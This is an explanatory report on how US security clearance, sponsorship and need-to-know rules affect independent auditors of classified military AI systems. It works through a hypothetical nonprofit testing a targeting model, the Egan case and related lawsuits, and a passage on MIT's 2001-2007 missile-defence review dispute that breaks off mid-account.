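# Who sponsors the auditor? Security clearances and independent evaluation of classified AI

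## What must an outsider have before examining a classified AI system?

The US government classifies information whose release could harm national security. An AI system counts as classified when it holds or processes such information, or when its design, its performance or the fact of its use is itself secret. Military and intelligence agencies run such systems. An outsider who wants to examine one needs a security clearance, and their employer usually needs one too. An official must then agree that the work requires the particular information in question. A government body, or a company that already holds a clearance, has to start this process on their behalf, because neither the outsider nor the employer can start it.

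Most people with clearances barely notice that last rule, because their employer builds or services something the government has ordered. It is a bigger obstacle for an outside auditor, a person or group that examines an AI system and reports on it but works for neither the agency nor the system's developer. The likely candidates are universities and nonprofits. The audited agency, the part of government that owns or uses the system, is often best placed to request clearances for them. An agency that would rather not have its system examined can simply not make the request, without having to refuse anybody.

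In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit with twelve staff wants to test a language model inside a classified targeting system. A US military command uses the system to sort intelligence reports and suggest targets, and has not promised to help with the test. The staff want to measure how often the model misreads a report and how often the human operators catch the mistake. Some of the intelligence is Top Secret, and some is in restricted compartments.

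### The terms, and who grants what

Under the presidential order on classification, available on govinfo, officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the damage to national security they could reasonably expect from its unauthorised disclosure. The level is Confidential for damage, Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which applies.

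A personnel clearance is a government finding that a person is eligible to receive classified information up to a stated level. For employees of most military contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, investigates the person's background and makes the finding. A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give a researcher the right to see any particular Top Secret document.

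A facility clearance is the equivalent finding about an organisation. The regulations call it an "entity eligibility determination", which is more accurate because it has little to do with buildings. The clearance depends on who owns and controls the organisation, according to a DCSA briefing quoted in Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide on a job site for cleared workers. The department that makes the finding is called the cognizant security agency. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, a guide on the same site, lists five: the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The Pentagon leaves the work to DCSA, so DCSA would decide whether to clear the nonprofit.

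The sponsor is the government body or cleared contractor that asks for the clearance and states why the person or organisation needs access.

Need-to-know is a separate decision that a cleared person needs particular classified information for an authorised government purpose. Whoever lawfully holds the information makes that decision. For the targeting system, officials of the command decide, and courts rarely overturn such decisions.

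Compartmented access is a permission needed in addition to a clearance. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that agencies divide into compartments to protect their sources and methods, and special access programs (SAPs) similarly protect especially sensitive projects. The agency that runs each compartment or program controls its list of approved people. Compartmented intelligence must stay inside a SCIF, a room or building that an accrediting official has approved for it.

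### How 32 CFR 117.9 works

The rules for organisations are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (32 CFR 117.9). They apply to all contractors, with an exception for a Homeland Security programme.

Under paragraph (a)(10), a contractor "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination"; only a government contracting activity or a currently cleared contractor may sponsor it. A government contracting activity is, roughly, the part of an agency with authority to award contracts. The sponsor may act at any point in the "contracting or agreement life cycle" at which the organisation must have access to take part, including the bidding stage. The word "agreement" suggests that a sponsor could base its request on something other than a purchase, such as a research agreement, although the nonprofit would still need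 an agency or a cleared company as the other party.

Under paragraph (c)(1), the organisation must also need access "in connection with a legitimate USG [US government] or foreign government requirement". This is the harder condition for the nonprofit, because someone in government must want the test done as government work. A foundation grant to study errors in targeting software does not meet this condition, and neither does the public's interest in the results. Even with a government requirement, DCSA must still judge that access is consistent with national security interests.

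The remaining conditions in paragraph (c) concern the organisation itself. It must exist under US law (or the law of a recognised tribe), be located in the United States, and have a record of lawful conduct. It also needs enough cleared staff to run its own security. Foreign ties can disqualify it. Three officers must hold clearances: a senior manager, a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. Jones notes that one employee can fill more than one of these posts, which helps an organisation of twelve. None of the staff may see classified material until DCSA has cleared the organisation, so the nonprofit cannot avoid this requirement by hiring a retired intelligence officer whose clearance is still active.

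Under paragraph (a)(3), an organisation needs a separate finding that it can store classified material, in addition to its clearance, before it can hold documents. The nonprofit could therefore have a Top Secret facility clearance and still have to run every test and write up every result on someone else's premises. This arrangement is common. Jones cites an April 2026 government audit in which roughly 5,000 cleared facilities, 40% of the programme, had no classified material on site.

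Some rules would help an auditor that found a sponsor elsewhere in government. Under paragraph (b), once one cognizant agency has reached a final finding, the others do not repeat the process. For example, a clearance the nonprofit obtained through work for the Department of Energy would generally remain valid for work with the military command, but it would not establish a need-to-know.

Paragraph (m) provides for a narrower option, the limited clearance, for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance", which seems to suit a one-off audit. Only a government contracting activity can request one, so a contractor willing to help the auditor cannot. The request must show a compelling need and give reasons for the limits, and the requesting agency must formally accept the risk. The clearance covers only that agency's information, and DCSA will not confirm to any other agency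 that it exists. The nonprofit would therefore need the command to request a limited clearance for it to test the targeting system.

A full facility clearance has no expiry date, but it depends on continuing work. Under paragraph (n)(1), DCSA may end it administratively if the organisation no longer needs access, after coordinating with the contracting activities concerned. This doesn't require misconduct; revocation, for organisations that cannot or will not protect secrets, falls under a different paragraph. When the clearance ends, the organisation must return its classified material to the contracting activity or dispose of it as DCSA instructs. If the command were the nonprofit's only customer, the nonprofit could lose its clearance when the project ended, and its classified test records could be left with the agency it had just examined.

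### What a sponsor has to send

DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* (2020) shows sponsors how to complete the online form. The sponsor enters the organisation's details, its proposed security officer, the contract, the levels of clearance and storage the work requires, and a government contact for the program. The sponsor also explains, without disclosing anything classified, what the organisation's employees will have to see, and must upload a justification. The guide's example is DD Form 254, which sets out a contract's classified access and security requirements.

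The documents a sponsor must submit depend on whether the contract has been awarded. Before the award, according to a DCSA briefing for industry (2019), the sponsor must supply the solicitation's number and dates, the classification level and a preliminary DD 254. DCSA rejects the request if bidders do not need classified information to bid. After the award, the sponsor sends the DD 254, the statement of work and written authorisation from the contracting activity.

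A contract is the usual justification because it is the ordinary written proof of the government requirement that paragraph (c)(1) calls for. According to the 2020 guide, DCSA's reviewers check for a legitimate need "in the performance of work on a classified contract", which is narrower than the regulation's "contracting or agreement". Other justifications are possible in principle, but a sponsor who relied on one would have to persuade a reviewer who expects a DD 254.

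There is a reasonable case for tying clearances to actual work, which limits the number of cleared organisations. Each one is another place from which secrets can leak and another for DCSA to supervise. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, reported that DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews of contractors in fiscal 2025 and documented 815 security violations, with a little over 470 staff and $160 million for its industrial security work. But the drafters of the rule had in mind companies that sell to the government. Requiring the buyer's consent adds no burden for those companies, because they have no work without a buyer, whereas an auditor can have worthwhile work without one.

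The regulation allows the nonprofit to go through a cleared contractor, perhaps the company that maintains the targeting system, but the command stays involved. The form names a government contact whom DCSA will probably call, and DCSA may reject the request if that person doesn't answer in time. Written authorisation from the contracting activity can also be necessary. Jones, relying on a 2022 DCSA briefing, says this applies only to access beyond the baseline security rules, which would probably include compartmented intelligence. The contractor also has reason to be cautious, because the command is its customer.

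If the request fails, the nonprofit may struggle to learn why. Under DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023), DCSA e-mails the reason to the sponsor and the government contact. It tells the nonprofit that the package has been returned or rejected, and refers it to the sponsor for details.

### How long it takes

DCSA publishes no average time for a facility clearance. Jones quotes the agency as saying it "is unable to provide a timeline due to many variables." According to Jones's account of DCSA's budget papers and newsletter, the agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending, down from 482 two years earlier. It handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. The usual faults are in ownership charts, answers about foreign ties, and lists of managers that contradict the organisation's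 own governance documents. Once DCSA accepts a sponsorship, the organisation has 20 days to submit its forms and 45 to submit investigation requests and fingerprints for its key managers. A small nonprofit applying for the first time will probably have its package returned at least once.

Contractor employees wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret clearance, according to the most recent DCSA figures, which the trade site ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026.

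| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

These averages cover all cases. Earlier reports counted only the fastest 90%, so the new numbers look worse even where nothing has changed. The long adjudication stage, in which officials weigh what the investigators found, does reflect a real queue. In February 2026, about 13,500 contractor cases were in investigation and another 12,200 awaited adjudication, according to DCSA's slides in the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where government and contractors discuss industrial security. A DCSA adviser told the committee that investigators had cleared much of their own backlog, which moved those cases into adjudication.

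Two sets of official figures for DCSA's whole caseload, which includes civil servants and soldiers, don't agree. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting, lists an inventory of 121,000 investigations in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Investigations took an average of 82 days for high-risk positions, which include those needing Top Secret clearances, and 57 days for moderate-risk positions. On the older measure, which counts only the fastest 90%, the averages were 67 and 49 days. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), for the same quarter, gives an inventory of over 152,000 and times of 60 and 40 days. Neither document reconciles the two sets. The ClearanceJobs figures are better for the nonprofit's planning, since they cover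 contractors' employees and measure the process from start to finish.

Industry representatives at the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting said accrediting a secure facility takes even longer, 12 to 18 months, and blamed a backlog at one accrediting organisation, which their slides don't name. This is the contractors' own estimate, and they were lobbying for faster approvals. Contractors' classified computer systems are authorised faster, in an average of 64 days against a limit of 90, according to DCSA.

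A nonprofit that had to build its own room could therefore wait well over a year before its first test, by which time the command might have replaced the model. It could save much of that time by working in the command's rooms. It might also rent access to a service provider's systems. NISPPAC's minutes describe a pilot scheme, under a 2025 defence law, that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work this way without building their own cleared facilities. In its latest strategic plan, DCSA also promises "rapid, risk-tiered" facility clearances through a new computer system. These measures don't change who has to request the clearance.

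### The nonprofit's seven decisions

The nonprofit needs these decisions, listed in order, before it can test the targeting model and keep testing it. Some can be made at the same time.

1. **Sponsorship.** The command's contracting activity, or a cleared contractor with a reason to bring the nonprofit in, asks DCSA to clear it and explains why it needs access. *In the audited agency's hands: yes.* The contractor route loosens the command's grip without removing it, for the reasons above.

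2. **Facility clearance.** DCSA accepts or rejects the sponsor's request, then decides whether the nonprofit meets the conditions in 117.9(c). *In the audited agency's hands: no.* DCSA does not answer to the command. Both belong to the Pentagon, however, and the under secretary who oversees DCSA is a Pentagon official, so the separation is weaker than it would be between two departments.

3. **Staff clearances.** DCSA investigates and adjudicates the three required officers and everyone who will work on the test. *In the audited agency's hands: no.* This decision takes months but seldom ends in refusal. The director of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Those are people for whom somebody had already asked, so the figure says nothing about the ones who never found a sponsor.

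4. **Need-to-know.** An official of the command decides that the testers require particular information: the model's inputs and outputs, say, or the records of past strikes against which to check them. *In the audited agency's hands: yes.* The command can also agree in part, and a test on a few chosen examples may tell the nonprofit very little.

5. **Compartmented access.** The agency that runs each compartment or program decides whether to add the testers to its list. *In the audited agency's hands: yes for the command's own programs, no for intelligence that other agencies supply.* Those other agencies can each refuse as well. Contractors have complained to NISPPAC for over a year that the military departments' nomination process for SCI is inefficient and that companies have too little authority to admit their own staff. An Air Force pilot cut processing times by 60 to 80%, according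 to a Pentagon official at the same meeting.

6. **A room and a computer account.** An accrediting official approves any new SCIF, and DCSA authorises any classified computers that the nonprofit runs itself under its industrial clearance. The command decides who may enter its own rooms and who gets an account on the targeting system. *In the audited agency's hands: yes for the account, and for the room if the testers work on the command's premises.* The nonprofit can rent or borrow a room elsewhere. It has no substitute for the account unless the command, or the model's developer with the command's permission, sets up a copy of the system.

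7. **Continued access.** The command can end the contract, withdraw need-to-know or close the account. If no other classified work remains, DCSA can then end the facility clearance under 117.9(n)(1). *In the audited agency's hands: yes, apart from DCSA's formal step.* A test that finds nothing wrong on its first run, and a serious fault on its third, depends on this decision more than on any of the others.

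An independent sponsor, which the audited agency does not direct, fund or overrule, would take the first decision away from the command. It could also protect part of the seventh, since DCSA would have no reason to end the nonprofit's clearance while the sponsor still had work for it. It would not change who controls need-to-know, the command's own programs or the account on the targeting system. If a proposal changed only the sponsor, the command could still prevent the nonprofit's twelve cleared staff from testing anything.

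## Who decides need-to-know, and can anyone overrule the decision?

Even with an outside sponsor and a full set of clearances, the nonprofit would depend on the command's need-to-know decision. Two presidential orders govern that decision, and neither provides an appeal for someone the command turns away. The secretary of defense and the president can overrule the command, and Congress can pass a law requiring access. Judges have occasionally tried to overrule an agency's need-to-know decision, but none of those attempts set a lasting precedent.

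### What the two orders require

Under section 4.1(a) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the classification levels, a person must be cleared, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need to know the information before getting access. The order defines need-to-know as a determination "within the executive branch" that the person requires the information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". President Clinton's Executive Order 12968, published in the Federal Register as *Access to Classified Information* (1995), has nearly the same definition but assigns the decision to "an authorized holder" of the information.

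An independent sponsor could help the nonprofit meet half of this definition. If the Department of Energy commissioned the test, for example, the work would be a governmental function. But the testers must also need last month's strike records to do that work, and the command decides whether they do because it holds the records. The wording is stricter for contractors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) requires that the information serve tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". A reluctant official could argue that a random sample of real intelligence reports would be useful to the testers but not essential.

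The official also has personal reasons to refuse. Executive Order 12968 makes holders responsible for confirming a need-to-know before they share anything, and for challenging requests that seem poorly founded. Under the classification order, an official who discloses secrets to an unauthorised person, even through negligence, can lose access, pay or employment. An official who turns away someone who did need the information faces no comparable penalty. Section 4.2(a) directs agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible", but only to people who already meet the three conditions, and someone the holder has refused does not meet the third, need-to-know.

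The two orders' rules on appeals treat a clearance differently from a need for access. If an agency finds one of the nonprofit's staff untrustworthy, section 5.2 of Executive Order 12968 entitles that person to a written explanation, the documents behind the decision (as far as security allows), a lawyer at their own expense, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. If the agency instead finds that the person has no need for access, that finding is "conclusive" under section 5.1. Section 5.1 covers the need for a given level of access, not for a particular document, but the order provides no appeal over particular documents either. Both orders say they create no rights enforceable in court.

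Section 4.4 of the classification order lets an agency waive need-to-know for historians, former presidents and vice presidents, and former senior appointees. The order has no such provision for technical auditors, and even historians need written approval from the agency where the information originated.

Another exception applies only to a government office, but it is more interesting for an auditor because it requires an agency to defend its refusal to somebody above it. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, checks whether agencies follow the classification rules and can inspect their programmes on site. An agency that wants to deny the office access to a category of information must send the president a written justification within 60 days, arguing that access would pose an exceptional risk. The office cannot see the information until the president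 answers. For special access programs, the agency can limit the inspection to the office's director and one employee, or to the director alone. The office reviews how agencies handle secrets and has no mandate to measure how well a targeting model works.

Section 4.1(i) may offer a way around the command. An agency that receives classified information from another agency can usually share it with a third agency, or with a "U.S. entity", without asking the originator. A second agency that already had the command's records could therefore make its own need-to-know decision. The definition of "U.S. entity" covers state and local bodies and companies that run critical infrastructure, but not universities or nonprofits as such, so the auditors would probably have to work for the second agency. The command can also block this route in advance by marking its records as requiring its consent for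 further sharing. With only the records, the auditors could study the system's past errors but could not run the model.

### The power to limit, deny or revoke access

Pentagon rules expressly preserve a command's power to refuse access, though the clause has moved over the years. An earlier rule, 32 CFR 117.52, left contracting activities free to "limit, deny, or revoke access" to classified information under their jurisdiction. Part 117 now contains a different rule, and its section on scope, 117.2, has no such clause as of July 2026.

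The wording survives in paragraph 1.1.d(2) of the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), a manual for government offices that the Pentagon last revised in 2021 (Change 2). It covers information under a component's "statutory, regulatory, or contractual jurisdiction". The Pentagon's components include its combatant commands, so the command that runs the targeting system might well hold this power in its own right. The clause confirms that nothing in the manual takes the power away, but doesn't create it. The clause's absence from part 117 gives contractors no right of access.

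Agencies can also grant access outside the industrial security programme. Under 117.2(b)(1), nothing in the industrial rule limits their authority to grant access to their own information "to any individual designated by them". A command that wanted the audit could in principle admit the nonprofit's staff as individuals, under the executive orders, without waiting for DCSA to clear the organisation. The staff would still need to be eligible and to sign nondisclosure agreements. The long facility-clearance process therefore looks less like a fixed obstacle, because it binds an auditor whom the agency treats as a contractor, and an agency head can admit people in other ways.

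The Department of Defense manual reserves the same freedom to the secretary of defense, who could admit the testers over the command's objection, but only to the Pentagon's own information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), the directive that binds every agency in the programme, gives certain categories of information a "controlling agency" with authority over access wherever the information is held. The National Security Agency (NSA) controls communications security information, the Department of Energy controls nuclear weapons data, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence controls compartmented intelligence. Some of the reports in the targeting system are compartmented, so the secretary would need another agency's agreement to let the testers see them.

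### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

Government lawyers who want judges to stay out of access decisions usually begin with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a base in Bremerton, Washington, that refitted Trident nuclear submarines and where every job counted as sensitive. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier firearms convictions he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had already been punished for his crimes and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. He could not keep the job without a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him.

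Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the civil service statute did not let the board examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The board could check only that the Navy had followed the required procedures, that it had actually denied the clearance, and that no nonsensitive job was available.

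Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, gave a statutory reason and a constitutional one. The statute required the board to uphold a dismissal only if most of the evidence supported it, but an agency may grant a clearance only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security. A board applying the first standard would reverse denials that the second required. Blackmun also wrote that the president's authority over classified information comes mainly from the role of commander in chief and exists without any grant from Congress. He considered predicting whether someone will betray secrets a judgment for experts, which an "outside nonexpert body" cannot sensibly review.

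Justice White, dissenting with Justices Brennan and Marshall, thought the majority had rewritten the statute. Congress had provided a separate route for dismissals on national security grounds, with a hearing inside the agency and no outside review. White thought that because the Navy had chosen the ordinary route instead, it should have accepted the appeal that came with it. He added that courts had heard earlier disputes over clearances without any documented harm to security, and that the board could have inspected secret evidence in private.

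Since then, people have disagreed about how much of Blackmun's opinion is binding. On the broad reading, the constitutional passage means that the president controls access to secrets and that courts, and perhaps Congress, cannot interfere. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) took the narrow view that the justices had decided what one statute meant and then digressed into presidential power. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2009), Fisher reviewed more than 180 later decisions and concluded that people had often misrepresented the case.

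The narrow reading fits the opinion better. Blackmun called the question narrow and wrote that courts have been reluctant to intrude in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress has legislated on access. A provision in the U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), dating from 1994, required the president to issue access procedures binding on every department, and Executive Order 12968 followed the next year. Congress has also given its own auditors and agencies' inspectors general statutory rights to information. But Blackmun was describing what judges do when there is no statute, which does not settle whether Congress could force an agency to admit an outside auditor if the president objected on national security grounds.

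Egan's case also differs from the nonprofit's because it was about eligibility, a prediction about one man's future behaviour. The command would be deciding relevance, since DCSA would already have found the testers trustworthy. A judge might be better placed to review that decision, because judges routinely decide what evidence a party needs. But Blackmun wrote in the opinion that the agency responsible for classified information must have broad discretion over who may have access to it, and those words cover need-to-know as well as clearances.

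Four months after *Egan*, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims against the agency, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. Recent lawsuits over revoked clearances depend partly on how far that ruling allows such claims. The ruling would help an auditor whom an agency had punished for criticism more than one who had never been granted access.

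### Three lawsuits in which judges took the other side

In each of these cases, a judge wanted lawyers to have classified information for use in a lawsuit, and the government replied that they had no need to know it.

Danny Stillman, a former intelligence official at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, wrote a book about China's nuclear weapons programme after several visits there. Government reviewers refused to let him publish parts of it. He sued, and in 2002 Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the government to let Stillman's lawyer read the disputed passages. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the order. It held that Sullivan should first have tried to decide, from the government's secret submissions, whether the passages were properly classified. He would need to decide whether the lawyer had a constitutional right to see them only if that proved impossible.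 Sullivan later ruled for the government without the lawyer's help. The 2003 decision still stands and leaves the constitutional question open.

The Al-Haramain litigation came closest to the nonprofit's situation. Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, sued over warrantless surveillance after the Treasury Department accidentally gave its lawyers a classified document that seemed to show the NSA had been listening to them. The government recovered the document. In January 2009 Judge Vaughn Walker, in San Francisco, ordered officials to process clearances for the lawyers so that they could argue the case properly. The government investigated the lawyers and found them suitable, but the NSA then decided they had no need to know and refused to show them anything. In May, Walker threatened to treat the government's liability as proven.

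Walker eventually avoided the confrontation by deciding the case on public evidence, and in 2010 he ruled that the surveillance had been unlawful. The appeals court threw out that judgment in 2012 because Congress had not allowed damages claims of this kind against the United States. The government won without ever reversing its refusal, and the court did not decide whether a judge can overrule the NSA on need-to-know. Walker had also relied on a theory that surveillance law displaces the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court. The Supreme Court rejected that theory in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022).

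A judge went further in *Horn v. Huddle*. Richard Horn, a drug enforcement agent posted to Burma, claimed that a State Department official and a CIA officer had arranged to eavesdrop on his home. By 2009 Judge Royce Lamberth had found that CIA officials misled the court about whether the CIA officer was still under cover. That August, Lamberth ruled that the lawyers on both sides, who had passed their security checks, needed to know classified information that their own clients already knew. He held that the government could not bind him with its contrary view when it was trying to control what happened in his courtroom. The government appealed, then settled with Horn for $3 million before the appeals court could rule. At the parties' request, Lamberth vacated his opinion in 2010, so it no longer has legal force as precedent.

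Walker and Lamberth had some leverage because the government was a party to a lawsuit and could lose it. Congress formalised that leverage for criminal cases in the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets a judge dismiss charges if the government will not release information the defence needs. An auditor has no such leverage. The command has no pending case to lose if it turns the nonprofit away, and the nonprofit would probably struggle to show a court that the refusal had violated any of its rights.

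### The security case for leaving the decision with the agency

One can argue for agency control without doubting auditors' loyalty, because every additional reader adds some risk, whether through carelessness, a compromised laptop or betrayal. If each of the nonprofit's twelve staff had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year (a made-up figure), and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%. A commander might reasonably find that too high for a document that identifies an informant.

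An audit also creates new secrets. A list of the kinds of report that a targeting model misreads would be more useful to an enemy than most of the reports themselves, because it would show how to fool the system. The classification order lets officials classify information about the vulnerabilities of systems, as well as compilations of individually harmless facts that together reveal something damaging. The auditors would be writing that kind of compilation, and many of them would work at institutions that ordinarily publish their work.

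The agency usually knows most about the harm a disclosure would do. An outsider may see a routine report about a truck convoy, while the command knows that only one person could have supplied the departure time. Other agencies and foreign governments also share intelligence on the understanding that the recipient will control who reads it. If they doubt that control, they may share less, which would make the targeting system worse.

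Finally, the agency is held responsible for a leak. In *Egan* the U.S. Supreme Court, quoting an earlier decision, wrote that an agency head who "must bear the responsibility" for protecting secrets should have the final say over whom to trust with them. An outside body that could order access would tend to approve too much of it, because it would get the benefits of the audit while the command would suffer most of the damage if something went wrong. A leak is also permanent, whereas an agency that wrongly refuses an auditor can reverse its decision later.

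### When the agency is also the subject

These arguments are strong on who should assess the danger of disclosure but much weaker on who should decide whether an audit is needed, and a need-to-know decision settles both questions at once. The commander knows better than anyone what would happen if the convoy report leaked. But the commander is not impartial about whether outsiders should measure how often the targeting model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, because the command could lose its system, budget or reputation if the result is bad.

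The argument from accountability has the same problem. It rests on the assumption that the person held responsible for a leak will weigh that risk against the value of letting someone in. A command has a reason to accept some risk from a contractor who will repair its system, because it gains from the repair. But most of the benefit of an auditor's visit may go to others, such as soldiers in another unit that is about to buy the same model, or civilians near its targets. The command would still suffer the consequences of a leak and the embarrassment of a critical report, so it has two reasons to refuse. This can happen even when the command acts in good faith, because an official who believes that the system works will see no need for anyone to test it.

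When the Navy dismissed Egan, a labourer, it had nothing to gain from finding him unreliable, and his clearance did not affect whether anyone would examine the Navy's own conduct. The reasons for deferring to an agency about someone like him apply poorly when the agency is choosing its own examiner, as the Pentagon was when it refused to admit investigators from MIT.

Refusing to admit an auditor can cause irreversible harm, just as admitting one can. The agency can admit an auditor next year, but it can't undo strikes it carries out in the meantime on a faulty model's advice. The added security risk also depends heavily on how many people already have access. With the same invented odds, twelve more readers would raise the expected number of leaks by about a quarter of one percent on a system with 5,000 readers, but by 30% on a program with 40. A refusal that makes sense for the smaller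 program may be hard to defend for the larger system.

Section 1.7(a) of the classification order addresses part of this conflict by forbidding officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. But no matching rule forbids an official to deny someone need-to-know for the same reasons, and an official who did so would rarely have to record why. People with lawful access to information can challenge its classification, first within the agency and then before an interagency panel, but the nonprofit's staff could do so only after the command had given them access.

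Separating the two judgments would keep most of what is valuable in the security argument. The command could still describe the harm that disclosure would do and propose limits, such as removing informants' details or keeping all the work in its own rooms. Someone outside the command would decide whether the audit was worth doing on those terms. If the command disagreed, it could appeal to a higher authority with written reasons, much as agencies already must when they want to exclude the Information Security Oversight Office. The drawback is that an official who knows less about the sources would occasionally misjudge the risk. Such mistakes may be unacceptable for the most tightly held compartments, where it would be reasonable to leave the final decision with the agency or the president.

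## How have clearances been used to stop or remove reviewers?

In 2003 MIT was in much the same position as the nonprofit. It wanted cleared outside experts to examine classified missile defence work, but the Pentagon agency responsible refused them access. The dispute ran from 2001 to 2007 and is the closest precedent for an agency turning away outside auditors. Officials have also used clearances to stop an inquiry inside government and, more recently, to punish lawyers and whole organisations.

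### How MIT came to investigate a classified review

On 24 June 1997 a rocket carried an infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and nine decoys. The Pentagon wanted an interceptor that could tell warheads from decoys, and TRW, a subcontractor to Boeing, had written software to do this. TRW ran the software on the sensor's data only after the flight, and reported that it had picked out the mock warhead.

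Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had dismissed in 1996, was already suing the company for allegedly misleading the government about the software. She was suing on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, so the Justice Department had to decide whether to join her, and it asked the Pentagon's criminal investigators to examine her claims. A technical contractor to the missile programme assessed the software first, but one investigator doubted that the contractor could be objective, according to the Pentagon's eventual report, *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007). The missile-defence office therefore commissioned a second review in 1998.

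The five new reviewers worked for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), private nonprofit laboratories and institutes that serve a government sponsor under long-term agreements. Two of them came from Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Pentagon. They finished their report in January 1999, judging that the software worked but needed some redesign to make it more robust. According to *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006), an MIT committee's account of the case, the reviewers' report was intended for about a dozen officials. Two months after they finished, the Justice Department decided not to join Schwartz's lawsuit.

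Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who thought the missile-defence system could not work, read a draft of this review with the secret passages blacked out. In May 2001 he told MIT's president that the review was fraudulent. MIT took ten months to open an inquiry. It was unsure whether its misconduct rules covered a government report, and it was arguing with Pentagon security agents, who wanted MIT to retrieve copies of the draft. The missile agency had decided that the draft still contained secrets, although anyone could find it on the web.

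Access was not a problem once the inquiry began, because the provost appointed Edward Crawley, an aeronautics professor with the necessary clearance. Crawley read the classified review and questioned both Postol and the Lincoln scientists. In his first draft, he found no evidence of misconduct. Postol objected in detail, and Crawley left six questions open in his final report in November 2002. He still made no finding of misconduct, but wrote that a full investigation would have to settle the matter.

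### The refusal of May 2003

MIT proposed a small group of cleared experts with no connection to the university to investigate. In February 2003 the provost notified the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), the successor to the office that had commissioned the review, of the plan. In May the MDA replied that it would not let the investigators see any classified documents. Without disputing their clearances, it relied on the stricter need-to-know test for contractors and said their work was not "essential" to a classified contract.

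Canizares and colleagues explain that the manual governing contractors usually leaves need-to-know decisions at Lincoln Laboratory to MIT's managers. The MDA overrode them by using the Pentagon's reserved power to refuse access. MIT could not proceed even though it had a facility clearance, cleared investigators and a long-standing contract, all of which the nonprofit would have to acquire.

The MDA had two other reasons. Officials said they could not show MIT's investigators what they had just withheld from a judge. The Pentagon had claimed the state secrets privilege over some of the same documents in Schwartz's litigation in January 2003, and a court dismissed her suits the following month. The MDA also considered the investigation unnecessary because GAO and the FBI had already found no fraud or misconduct.

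The claim about GAO and the FBI is weak. GAO had written that its staff "did not replicate the evaluations" and could not vouch for their accuracy, and the FBI had been looking for crimes. MIT argued that neither had addressed Crawley's six questions. The argument about the lawsuit was more serious, and the MIT committee came to believe that the lawsuit was the main cause of the impasse. The lawsuit does not explain everything, though. Godfrey notes that in 2004 the MDA was still describing Postol's allegations as an attempt to "misuse the academic research process" by reviving complaints that others had rejected.

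The MDA then classified Crawley's report as Secret and told MIT to gather and lock up every copy, including drafts and comments. MIT could no longer openly discuss the questions it wanted to investigate.

Over the next two years MIT offered extra safeguards and alternative procedures, and its leaders lobbied officials inside and outside the Pentagon. They made no progress until the autumn of 2005, after both MIT and the MDA had changed leaders. The Pentagon then agreed to investigate the six questions itself, and began in February 2006, 33 months after the refusal. MIT's misconduct cases usually take nine to twelve months, and the committee estimated that the complications had added 39 to 45 months to this one.

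### What the Pentagon's own investigation found

The Pentagon chose Brendan Godfrey, a physicist who directed the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. At MIT's insistence, it also appointed Norman Augustine as an outside adviser. Augustine was a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and a former member of MIT's governing board. The agreed plan would have denied the adviser access to the documents covered by the state secrets claim, but Augustine wrote in the report's foreword that he had full access. Over nine months, the two men questioned 49 people and reviewed more than 160 documents. They could not compel anyone to talk, but only one person declined.

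Godfrey found no research misconduct on any of the six questions and recommended that the authorities dismiss the charges and publicly exonerate the two Lincoln scientists. His findings about the quality of their review were mixed.

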